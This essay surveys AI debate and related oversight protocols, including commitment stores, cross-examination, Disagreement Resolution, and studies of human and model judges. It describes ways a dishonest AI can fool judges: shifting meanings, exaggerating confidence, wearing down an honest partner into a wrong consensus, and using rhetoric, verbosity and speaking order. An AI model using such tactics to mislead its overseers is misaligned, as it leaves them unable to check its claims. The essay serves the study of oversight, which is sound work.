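In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin described holding speakers to what they say by giving each participant in a dialogue a commitment store, a public list of the claims he has made or accepted. Asserting a claim adds it to the list, and withdrawing it removes it. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) by distinguishing assertions, which a speaker must defend if challenged, from concessions, which he only agrees not to dispute. They also set rules for when a participant may take back a commitment.

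Suppose the reviewer keeps such a record while she discusses the deleted check with the system.

| Move | Added to the system's list | Added to the reviewer's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system asserts that refunds work as before. She doesn't accept this yet. | Refunds work as before. | Nothing |
| 2. She points out that the patch deletes a check on refunds, and the system agrees. | The patch deletes a check. | The patch deletes a check. |
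| 3. She asks how refunds can work as before. The system answers that another file checks every refund. | Another file checks every refund. | Nothing |
| 4. She grants that the deletion is harmless if that is true. | Nothing | If another file checks every refund, the deletion is harmless. |
| 5. She shows that the other file skips refunds to gift cards, and the system agrees. | The other file skips gift cards. | The other file skips gift cards. |

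After the fifth move, the system's list contains a contradiction, so the system must withdraw its claim that the other file checks every refund. It must then find another defence for its original assertion or withdraw that too. The reviewer's concession in the fourth move does not weaken her position, because she accepted only an "if" statement and its condition has turned out to be false.

The record does not show what the system believes. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, describe the participant in a game like Hamblin's as "thin", meaning that it makes moves but has no inner properties that affect the weight of its arguments. That suits AI oversight well, because the reviewer can enforce the norm of standing by one's claims if they keep the record and reject any patch whose defence contradicts itself.

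A record isn't enough if a system can withdraw claims without penalty, because it can then assert whatever it likes and retract only what the reviewer disproves. Treating silence as agreement is also a problem. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, describes the usual view that an assertion becomes common ground if nobody challenges it, and Hamblin's rules work in a similar way. Between friends this saves time, but a reviewer who receives a list of 300 changes would be committed to claims she had never read. An overseer should reverse the default, so that nothing counts as agreed until she accepts it.

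### How debate acquired cross-examination

A commitment store also fails if its entries are vague, because a speaker can keep the words but change their meaning. Barnes and Christiano countered this trick with cross-examination in their debates about physics problems.

A shift of meaning could defeat even the method of counting primes by halves. Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. She can defend whichever half Bob disputes, by listing 2, 3 and 5 for the lower half or 5 and 7 for the upper. Either list is fine on its own, and the judge looks at only one of them, so she never sees that Alice has counted 5 twice.

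Under cross-examination, Bob can question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made the statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, and Bob can quote its answers to the judge. For example, he can ask it whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says yes and Alice later says no, he can show the judge the inconsistency. If they give the same answer, Alice is committed to one meaning, and Bob can attack the count that is false under that meaning. In debates between people, a teammate who sees only the speaker's notes up to that point can stand in for the copy.

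The rule substitutes for a missing norm. Even if Alice doesn't care about using words consistently, she no longer benefits from shifting their meaning. In theory, with perfect debaters, the rule also expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Alice can claim to have such a solution in mind without writing it out, and Bob can question her copies about different parts of it to check that she isn't inventing it as she goes.

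Ordinary reviewers could use this technique too. After the system describes its patch, the reviewer can save the conversation, open several copies, and ask the system in each one what "changes nothing else" covers. A court can't do this with a human witness. Honest systems will sometimes fail the test too, because two copies of a model may answer an obscure question differently by chance. An opponent who wants to win has an incentive to look for such questions.

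Barnes and Christiano made other changes to clarify what debaters were committing themselves to. Whether a claim is true can be ambiguous, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king, so they had debaters argue about which of two answers was better.

Barnes and Christiano also had to deal with exaggerated confidence. Suppose the honest probability of some claim is 98%, but a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a score for the accuracy of the probabilities. One standard rule scores each debater by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the true outcome. Under this rule, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 points higher than an honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 points lower when it is false.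 On average she scores about 0.09 points lower, so she does better to give the honest figure.

### Who is answerable for a model's claims

Proving a claim false doesn't settle who owes an explanation to the person who relied on it. If a friend tells you the bank is open on Sunday and you find it shut, she owes you at least an apology. Löhr points out that such obligations are directed, meaning the speaker owes them to the particular people she spoke to. When a chatbot makes the false statement, we look for somebody to hold to account and may find nobody suitable. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

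Many philosophers treat the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for the company or engineers behind it, roughly as an order form does. Philip Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise or an assertion. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn discuss the idea that asserting something exposes the speaker to a penalty. This requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to it, and that losing it be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think language models fail the last condition because the models have no interests.

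Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple purchases. If you order chocolate through a voice assistant and get socks, the shop owes you the chocolate. But he also imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that learns from its owner and comes with a warning that it will make mistakes at first. You tell it to turn the oven on at six, it agrees, and you come home to cold food. The maker can reply that the product isn't faulty and is still learning, and the engineers neither controlled nor foresaw what it said. Löhr concludes that only the assistant itself is left to hold responsible, so we must either widen our notion of responsibility to cover it, which he prefers, or accept that it never really agreed to anything.

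His example depends heavily on that warning. A shop that puts a learning system in charge of its payments has received the warning, but its customers haven't. If refunds go wrong, the customers will blame the shop, and the shop will want to know who approved the patch. A human judge therefore takes on some responsibility for a claim when she accepts it, which gives her another reason not to accept claims she can't check.

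Enforcing a norm by incentives requires less than making a system answerable. The penalty only has to change what the system does next, even if it isn't bad for the system in Butlin and Viebahn's sense. A training reward can do this, but an apology can't, and neither can a promise to be more careful if the system won't remember making it.

### Conceding too easily and defending too readily

Under the concluding rule, a speaker should drop a claim when its defence has failed, but not just because somebody disagrees. Language models have long been bad at telling the difference. In 2023 Philippe Laban and colleagues at Salesforce gave ten models a series of classification tasks and challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and every model was less accurate afterwards. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows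 the trouble with using such questions for oversight. If a system abandons right answers under pressure, a judge learns little from seeing it abandon an answer.

Partial concessions are difficult for models too. Musi and colleagues cite research in which models struggled to take in new information or recognise a valid counterargument without also changing their basic position. A good arguer could admit that the other file skips gift cards and still argue that the patch fixes the double charging.

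Gajewska and colleagues studied attacks on a speaker's character, which put pressure on him but often give him no reason to concede. They took 97 exchanges from American presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another personally, and had five language models write replies to these attacks. The models played either a generic debater or the candidate under attack, with background from Wikipedia. A human expert and two language models then sorted the replies into three types.

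One of their examples comes from 2016, when Donald Trump said Hillary Clinton lacked the stamina to be president. A rebuttal offers evidence against the charge, such as how much she had travelled in office. An undercutter denies that the charge supports the conclusion, perhaps by saying the job doesn't require much stamina. A counterattack attacks the accuser's character, for instance by calling him a liar.

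| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models playing the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT-4.1 mini counterattacked in only 2% to 3% of its replies, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.1 did so in about a quarter. The models' counterattacks were often abusive. In the role of Trump, Grok mocked a former Miss Universe for her weight to defend him against the charge of embarrassing women.

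Gajewska and colleagues regard the shortage of counterattacks as a weakness and attribute it to safety training, though they did not test that explanation. They argue that politicians use counterattacks legitimately, since a speaker's credibility matters in an election. For an overseer, the shortage is mostly good, because a judge who wants to know whether a patch is safe learns more from a rebuttal than from an accusation against the critic. But judges may not penalise counterattacks unprompted, since people in the Amsterdam experiments were lenient towards the "you do it yourself" reply.

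The finding may not hold for models trained to win. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Alice's rebuttals included accusations against Bob. The study of presidential debates also had no category for admitting that a charge was fair, so it can't show whether the models would concede a point when they should.

### Letting the debaters agree

Debate discourages concession, since a debater who changes her answer loses. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach with Disagreement Resolution, a protocol that borrows from human mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute themselves instead of ruling on it.

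1. Two models answer a question separately, and each writes an argument for its answer.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement turns.
3. Each model keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have had five turns.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

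The tests used 620 multiple-choice questions from three sets of very difficult, mostly graduate-level problems. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one of the two debating models was right at the start, so picking one of their answers at random would be right half the time. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. One comparison was a debate in which neither debater could change its answer. In another, the debaters argued without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge read both.

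| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the better model | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judge and question set. But debate is a weak baseline here, since it did no better than the coin toss. With GPT-4o and Claude, two separate arguments worked better than a discussion between the models. On average, always taking the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have worked slightly better than judging the discussion, though the judge would have had to know which model was stronger.

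The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. When they did, GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their answer 605 times out of 607, so the outcome depended almost entirely on whether the models agreed on the right answer. Suppose the judge's accuracy is *q* both after a debate and when the models fail to agree. Disagreement Resolution then improves its accuracy only if the models' agreements are right more often than *q*. This fits the finding that the weakest judges gained 6.3 percentage points on average over debate, while stronger judges, which could make more use of a debate, did about three points worse.

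Jiang and colleagues also recorded every decision to keep or change an answer. Readers can use their figures to calculate how often each model changed a correct answer and how often it changed an incorrect one.

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so its concessions were no evidence that its answer had been wrong. Kimi's concessions were some evidence, although it still kept about half of its wrong answers. When both models conceded at once, they swapped answers and still disagreed. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, Claude's first answer was right 64% of the time when it disagreed with GPT-4o. After the two models discussed the question, the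 judge was right only 38% of the time.

The models' stated confidence was little help. Jiang and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and the published scores imply that GLM-4.6 almost always chose "high", whether its final answer was right or wrong. They conclude that the protocol would work better with better-calibrated models. They didn't train any models with the protocol, so nobody knows whether training would make concessions more informative or just more frequent.

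In debate, designers try to make conceding unnecessary, but Disagreement Resolution needs models that hold the norm of conceding when, and only when, they are wrong. Jiang and colleagues explicitly assume models that follow instructions and reason reliably. They write that debate and Disagreement Resolution are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is fundamentally dishonest.

Their own figures suggest that Disagreement Resolution may be more vulnerable than debate. Suppose a dishonest model never stops defending a wrong answer, while its honest partner starts with the right one. If the partner concedes as readily as GPT-4o did, there is an 86% chance that both will back the wrong answer after one turn, and they almost certainly will after five. Even a partner as firm as Kimi would concede within five turns about 79% of the time, if the risk is the same at every turn. Once both models agree,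 the judge would almost certainly accept the wrong answer. In a debate the honest model can't change sides, so the judge would at least hear the case for the right answer to the end.

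## How judges weigh arguments

Holding her ground doesn't help an honest debater if the judge can't tell that she has the better case. When AI systems are free to say whatever wins, the judge has to apply the discussion norms herself, by noticing when an objection goes unanswered and giving no credit for length or confident wording. An influential psychological theory suggests that people are good at this.

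### Arguing without trust

Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why do humans reason?* that if speakers can profit from misleading their listeners, the listeners do better to stop listening. A few statements, such as "I am not mute", are proved true by being spoken, but most aren't. Listeners therefore practise "epistemic vigilance", judging how far to trust the speaker and checking whether the message fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing that it would be inconsistent to keep those premises and reject his conclusion. Mercier and Sperber think people evolved the ability to reason mainly for such exchanges, not to improve their private thinking.

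The theory predicts that people reason differently when they give arguments than when they hear them. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier imagines a couple choosing a flat. Sarah prefers one in Soho and Martin one in Brooklyn. Martin argues that his commute would be shorter. He looks only for points that support his side, and he waits for Sarah's reply because that takes less effort than anticipating it. When she says that her commute would be longer, he points out that she goes to work only twice a week. As the listener, Sarah has to be more critical, since a bad argument could leave her with the worse flat. But she must also be willing to accept a good argument from someone she doesn't trust, or she would gain nothing by listening.

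If this is right, oversight by argument doesn't need unbiased speakers. Alice and Bob can each argue for their own side, as people do anyway, and a vigilant judge corrects for their bias.

In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people working alone say that the ball costs 10 cents, and they find reasons to support that answer. In a group, one member who has the right answer (5 cents) nearly always convinces the others. People who were very sure of the wrong answer are just as likely as less confident people to change their minds after reading an argument for the right one. Even three-year-olds are more likely to believe someone who says the dog went this way because he saw it than someone who says it went this way because it went this way.

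But the bat and ball is an unusually easy case for a judge, because anyone can check the answer of 5 cents once somebody suggests it. The theory also has two conditions that oversight may not meet. People are most demanding when they disagree with a conclusion, so a reviewer who already thinks the payment patch is fine may let a weak argument for it pass. Mercier adds that a discussion works only if the participants share some incentives, even if all they share is a wish to be right. Everyone in the group solving the puzzle wants the right answer. In an AI debate, only the judge is assumed to want it, and the protocol has to rely on each debater's wish to beat the other.

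People's existing beliefs also affect how good an argument seems to them. Deans-Browne and Singmann, in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people what they believed about eight political claims and then had them rate arguments for those claims. Participants rated good arguments above bad ones, as the theory predicts, but their beliefs could affect the ratings more than the quality of the arguments. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* lists several earlier studies with similar results. Mercier argues that people often assess an argument fairly and then reject its conclusion because they have other reasons to doubt it. That doesn't explain why they would rate the argument itself as worse, and Mercier lists whether prior beliefs bias the assessment as an open question.

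### People judging debates

After the first experiments, which used images, researchers tested debate on hard reading-comprehension questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2022, one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer these questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and co-authors gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate then beat consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-authors confirmed that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and found that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Zachary Kenton and co-authors reported the same year that when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

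Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct beliefs that people already hold. They collected 507 human judgments on scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the true statement was that American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

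Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among participants who instead questioned a single consultant, which argued for either the true or the false statement.

The main result is less secure than it looks. The percentages imply that 92 people read a debate in this experiment and 53 of them ended up with the right answer. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Because these readers started below 50% accuracy, some of them could have improved just by dropping a false belief and guessing. But two further groups also read a debate before discussing it with others. With them included, accuracy among the 324 readers rose from about 48% to about 59%, which is unlikely to be luck. It is less clear whether the correction extends to other points on the same topic. When Carro and colleagues asked another group about one, 58.4% answered correctly, which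 was not significantly better than chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people hold firm opinions. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposing sides, citing sources, and the judges could question them. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancy. Sceptics improved under both arrangements, and more with debate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

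The consultancy figures show how well people judge an argument when nobody answers it. When a judge was wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, she changed her mind 75% of the time. When she was right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, she changed her mind 51% of the time. So people did respond to the quality of the case, as the argumentative theory predicts, but a lone consultant could still often mislead them.

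Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured the judges' stated confidence with the Brier score, on which lower is better and someone who always says "50%" gets 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so those who heard only a consultant would have scored better by always saying "50%".

### When style moves the verdict

A judge who applies the norms should ignore padding and reject bad inferences. To test whether people do this, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had language models write debates about four detective stories (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had most often thought guilty. Both sides had to stick to facts from the story.

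They then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four devices:

- Anchoring: the speaker exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to the information they hear first.
- Fallacies: the speaker uses bad reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man.
- Jargon: the speaker adds technical or legal language that contributes nothing.
- Verbosity: the speaker goes on for longer and adds an extra supporting reason.

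Each of 369 people read one of the 68 resulting debates and named the guilty party. On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers measured this shift from a midpoint, so moving a device from one side to the other changed each side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. No single device's effect was statistically significant, because too few people read the debates that used it.

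Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six language models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away; otherwise they generated another. The debates were therefore selected for rhetoric that works on models. This is reasonable if the worry is a system that has learned what works, but the debates are little evidence of how often such rhetoric would arise.

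The other feature matters more for debate. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still answering the original speech and never said "that is a false dilemma" or "those legal terms add nothing". The experiment tests whether readers catch these breaches unaided, and they often don't. It can't show whether an opponent would have undone the trick's effect by pointing it out.

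After giving their verdicts, only 30% of readers correctly named the side that had used a device, and only 11% identified the device. Of those who named the correct side, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the other readers. Spotting the device may have made them less likely to be swayed by it, but people who had just voted against a side may also have been more willing to call it biased.

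Speaking order seems to have mattered at least as much as any device. Readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they sided with the first speaker about six times in ten whether that speaker was right or wrong. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of this preference may come from the stories themselves.

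### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave several models the same questions and debates that the human readers saw. The table shows the results for judges given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
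| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer the questions correctly before reading the arguments, so they had little room to improve. Gemma, a very small model, could also answer more than half of them correctly, but after reading both sides it did no better than chance.

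The researchers also instructed some judges to start from a false belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to keep its assigned belief. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% under a false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% under a true one. Debate made Gemini 2.5 Pro more likely to abandon a false belief, raising its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. But instructing a judge to hold a belief is a poor substitute for the judge actually believing it. The prompt told each judge to answer from an assigned point of view and also to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough, so a judge that kept its assigned belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

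*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the clearest account of when a critic helps a judge that can see the whole problem. On programming problems and visual puzzles, one model proposed an answer, a copy of it acted as critic and was free to agree, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. In three of the five pairings, judges that heard the critic did better than judges that heard only the proposer defend itself. They scored 7 to 16 points higher on an average of how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong ones. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

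In the pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge stopped checking. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own verification in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in only 31% when it also heard a critic.

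In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who ran these experiments, describe a case of each kind. In the successful one, a program had to build a tree-shaped network of *n* points whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge checked the sample cases, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case where the program would fail, three points with a required total of 3, when the minimum is 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

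In the unsuccessful case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result when *n* was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks that looked like verification, but filled it in without looking at the code. The judge wrote in the table that the program treated 0 as a special case, which was false, and dismissed the objection with high confidence.

When debate worked, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, so a developer could have got almost the same accuracy by asking the critic for its verdict, without a judge. A judge is useful because the critic may be lying, but these critics had no incentive to lie. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges gave the same verdict after hearing only the critic's opening statement as they did after further rounds of rebuttal. The proposer's reply could matter more when the critic invents faults, as some trained critics do.

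### Right answers with bad reasons

A judge can agree with a conclusion without having weighed the argument for it. To separate the two, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, wrote mathematics solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, left out an essential step, or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. They then asked models and people whether each solution was flawless.

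The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. But GPT-5 caught only 51.6% of the faulty solutions, and the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. The 195 human participants solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the faulty solutions. The human and model scores aren't directly comparable, because the people saw only easier problems.

One problem concerned a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. In a circular solution, a student wrote that the number of trucks must be 20 by the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, and its reasoning summary credited the student with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which the student had never written.

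Sun and colleagues explain this as answer confirmation. A model often works out the answer, sees that it matches the solution's, and then rationalizes the steps or fails to examine them. They tested this explanation on four models whose internal workings they could alter. While a model was reading a faulty solution it had previously accepted, they replaced its internal representation of the right answer with that of a wrong one. This reversed more than half of the verdicts in every model, although the written reasoning was unchanged.

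The judges may also have made some of these errors because they were too cooperative. In ordinary conversation, a speaker who leaves out an obvious step is following Grice's maxim of quantity, and a good listener fills it in. People were close to chance on solutions with a missing step, and all the models did poorly on them too, although the instructions said to count such gaps as flaws. Filling gaps is a weakness in a judge, because an AI system can leave out the step that doesn't work and let the judge supply a better one.

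The human results also support the argumentative theory less than they first seem to. People were slightly worse at catching faulty solutions than at solving the problems, even though guessing whether a solution is flawless works half the time and guessing an answer almost never does. The study does support a difference between people and models, since the models' performance dropped far more from solving to judging.

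In real oversight the judge usually can't work out the answer, so she can't make this mistake. But it still matters when a developer tests a model judge on problems with known answers. The judge may score well by solving the problems itself, and the test won't show whether it can assess an argument about a problem it can't solve.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The simplest form of oversight by argument is asking for a justification, which relies on the same skill. Studies have found that justifications can help, by making people readier to accept right answers than wrong ones, but can also do harm, by making people accept everything.

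*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could not verify the model's answers. Both reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards made people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Only a format the researchers call dual explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The model was right 60% of the time.

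| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Answered correctly when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the model's explanations, people did better than the model did alone. They still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

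The most likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an explanation. If the explanation says that a passage implies something, she can reread the passage. In the other experiment, people could only judge whether the explanation sounded right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, is consistent with this. Participants relied most on the evidence behind the AI system's output, whether or not they also saw an explanation, and they used explanations mainly as a sign of where the system might be unreliable. They also looked at the sources far more when the evidence appeared next to the output than when they were given the usual links.

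Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among their detective-story readers. Those who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive. Some stories may have had stronger physical evidence than others, so the difference doesn't prove that instructing judges to look for such evidence would help.

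### Panels, votes and other remedies

If one judge is unreliable, several might do better. In two of the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who judged debates alone were right 61.3% of the time on average. If three judges with that accuracy make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 67% of the time, and a majority of seven about 73%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority does no better than one judge. When a shared bias pushes each judge's accuracy below 50%, voting makes things worse. Liu's readers were right 41% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke second, and a majority of three such readers would be right only about 37% of the time.

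Carro and colleagues regrouped their participants' individual verdicts to simulate group votes. After debate, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by each person's confidence was right 65.3% of the time. These were the best results for any arrangement with human judges, but they were only one and four points above the average person judging alone. Discussing the debate with others did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

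An overseer can also use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to accept. Among people who were at least 85% confident after the debate, 75% were right. But only 28% of verdicts met that standard, so she would need another way to settle the rest.

Panels of models did worse. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not reliably improve results under any arrangement. Forcing panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels where two of the three judges had started with the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. In the same-model panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%), even though they were more confident when they were right.

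Mixing different models reversed this. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a right one 11.1% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave the mixed judges invented personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models. They did not test voting with mixed panels, which would be the natural next step because voting did better than discussion elsewhere.

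Other remedies try to change how each judge works. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing from courts, where checklists have made judges' decisions more consistent. The judge of a debate would assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before giving a verdict. Nobody has yet shown that this makes verdicts on AI debates more accurate. Elasky and colleagues recommend auditing a model judge before anyone relies on it. The auditor would take some problems with known answers, check that the critic spots errors better than the judge does, and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

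### Why the studies disagree

Debate helps most when the debaters can tell the judge something she doesn't know. In the 2023 and 2024 studies, they could quote a text she hadn't seen, and in the COVID-19 study they had references. Most people know little about supersonic aviation policy. The larger models in the same experiment already knew the facts, and Carro and colleagues think this is why debate helped them so little.

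New information is not enough if the judge can't tell what follows from it. Liu's readers learned everything about each case from the debaters, and they still did little better than chance. The facts fitted both suspects, so the verdict depended on interpretation, which wording and order influence most. A passage from a hidden text or an input that makes a program fail leaves much less room for interpretation. The judge's ability also matters, as the small Gemma model shows, because an argument that a stronger judge could have checked may be mere rhetoric to a weaker one.

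The studies also measured different things. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates that used a rhetorical device with debates that didn't. Both results can be true, because a judge who learns something from a debate can still be swayed by how the debaters phrased their arguments. Liu's experiment had no group that heard only one side, so it can't show that debate is more vulnerable to rhetoric than the alternatives. A single consultant using the same devices might have swayed judges more.

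Carro's readers were about nine points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and the rhetorical devices in Liu's experiment moved verdicts by about the same amount, although the tasks differ. Such devices could cancel most of the benefit of debate if only dishonest debaters used them. If honest debaters used them too, their effects might cancel out, but training would then reward both sides for rhetoric.

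Consultancy is also a weak baseline. In both Carro's and Rahman's studies, the consultant argued for a false answer half the time. A real system would choose its own answer, and on many questions a person who just believed the system would be right more often than Carro's readers were after a debate. Elasky and his co-authors avoided this problem by letting the proposer defend whatever answer it had reached, and debate still helped in three of five pairings. The case for debate is strongest when the overseer has reason to doubt that the system is trying to answer correctly.

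These results suggest that the reviewer of the payment patch should ask a critic for claims she can test. If the critic says that the other file skips refunds to gift cards, she can check by refunding one. If it only calls the patch reckless and badly designed, she has nothing but its tone to go on and should ask for a case in which the patch fails.

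## Arguers who know more than their judge

The reviewer can't test everything the critic says. Suppose the critic warns that the check in the other file will let through two refunds for one payment if they arrive within milliseconds of each other. The system that wrote the patch replies that the database makes this impossible. The reviewer knows little about databases and can't run the test herself, so she has to decide which of two better-informed parties to believe.

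Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/two-expert problem. His novice either has no opinions on the subject or doesn't trust her opinions enough to judge between the experts, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide. Some of what the experts say is "exoteric", meaning she can find out whether it is true. For example, the reviewer can see that the patch deletes a check. But most of an expert's argument is "esoteric", like the claim that the database locks a payment's record during a refund. The novice can't tell whether such a claim is true, or how strongly it supports the conclusion.

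She may still be able to work out which expert is more likely to know. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that a novice has little hope of settling the issue directly but is sceptical that judging the experts works much better. Goldman also has doubts about most of these kinds of evidence, and some are less reliable when the experts are AI systems.

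### Who argues better

Suppose one expert answers every point a second expert makes, while the second leaves several points unanswered. Goldman thinks a novice who can't tell whether the answers are any good may still take this pattern as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He has less faith in speed and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both without knowing the subject better. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it.

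Training on a judge's verdicts rewards debaters for seeming to have an answer for everything. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic hardly ever conceded, whether or not it had a case, so a novice would have seen two parties who both had an answer for everything. An obfuscated argument even makes the honest debater look like the lesser expert, because the honest debater can't locate the flaw.

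### Copies that agree

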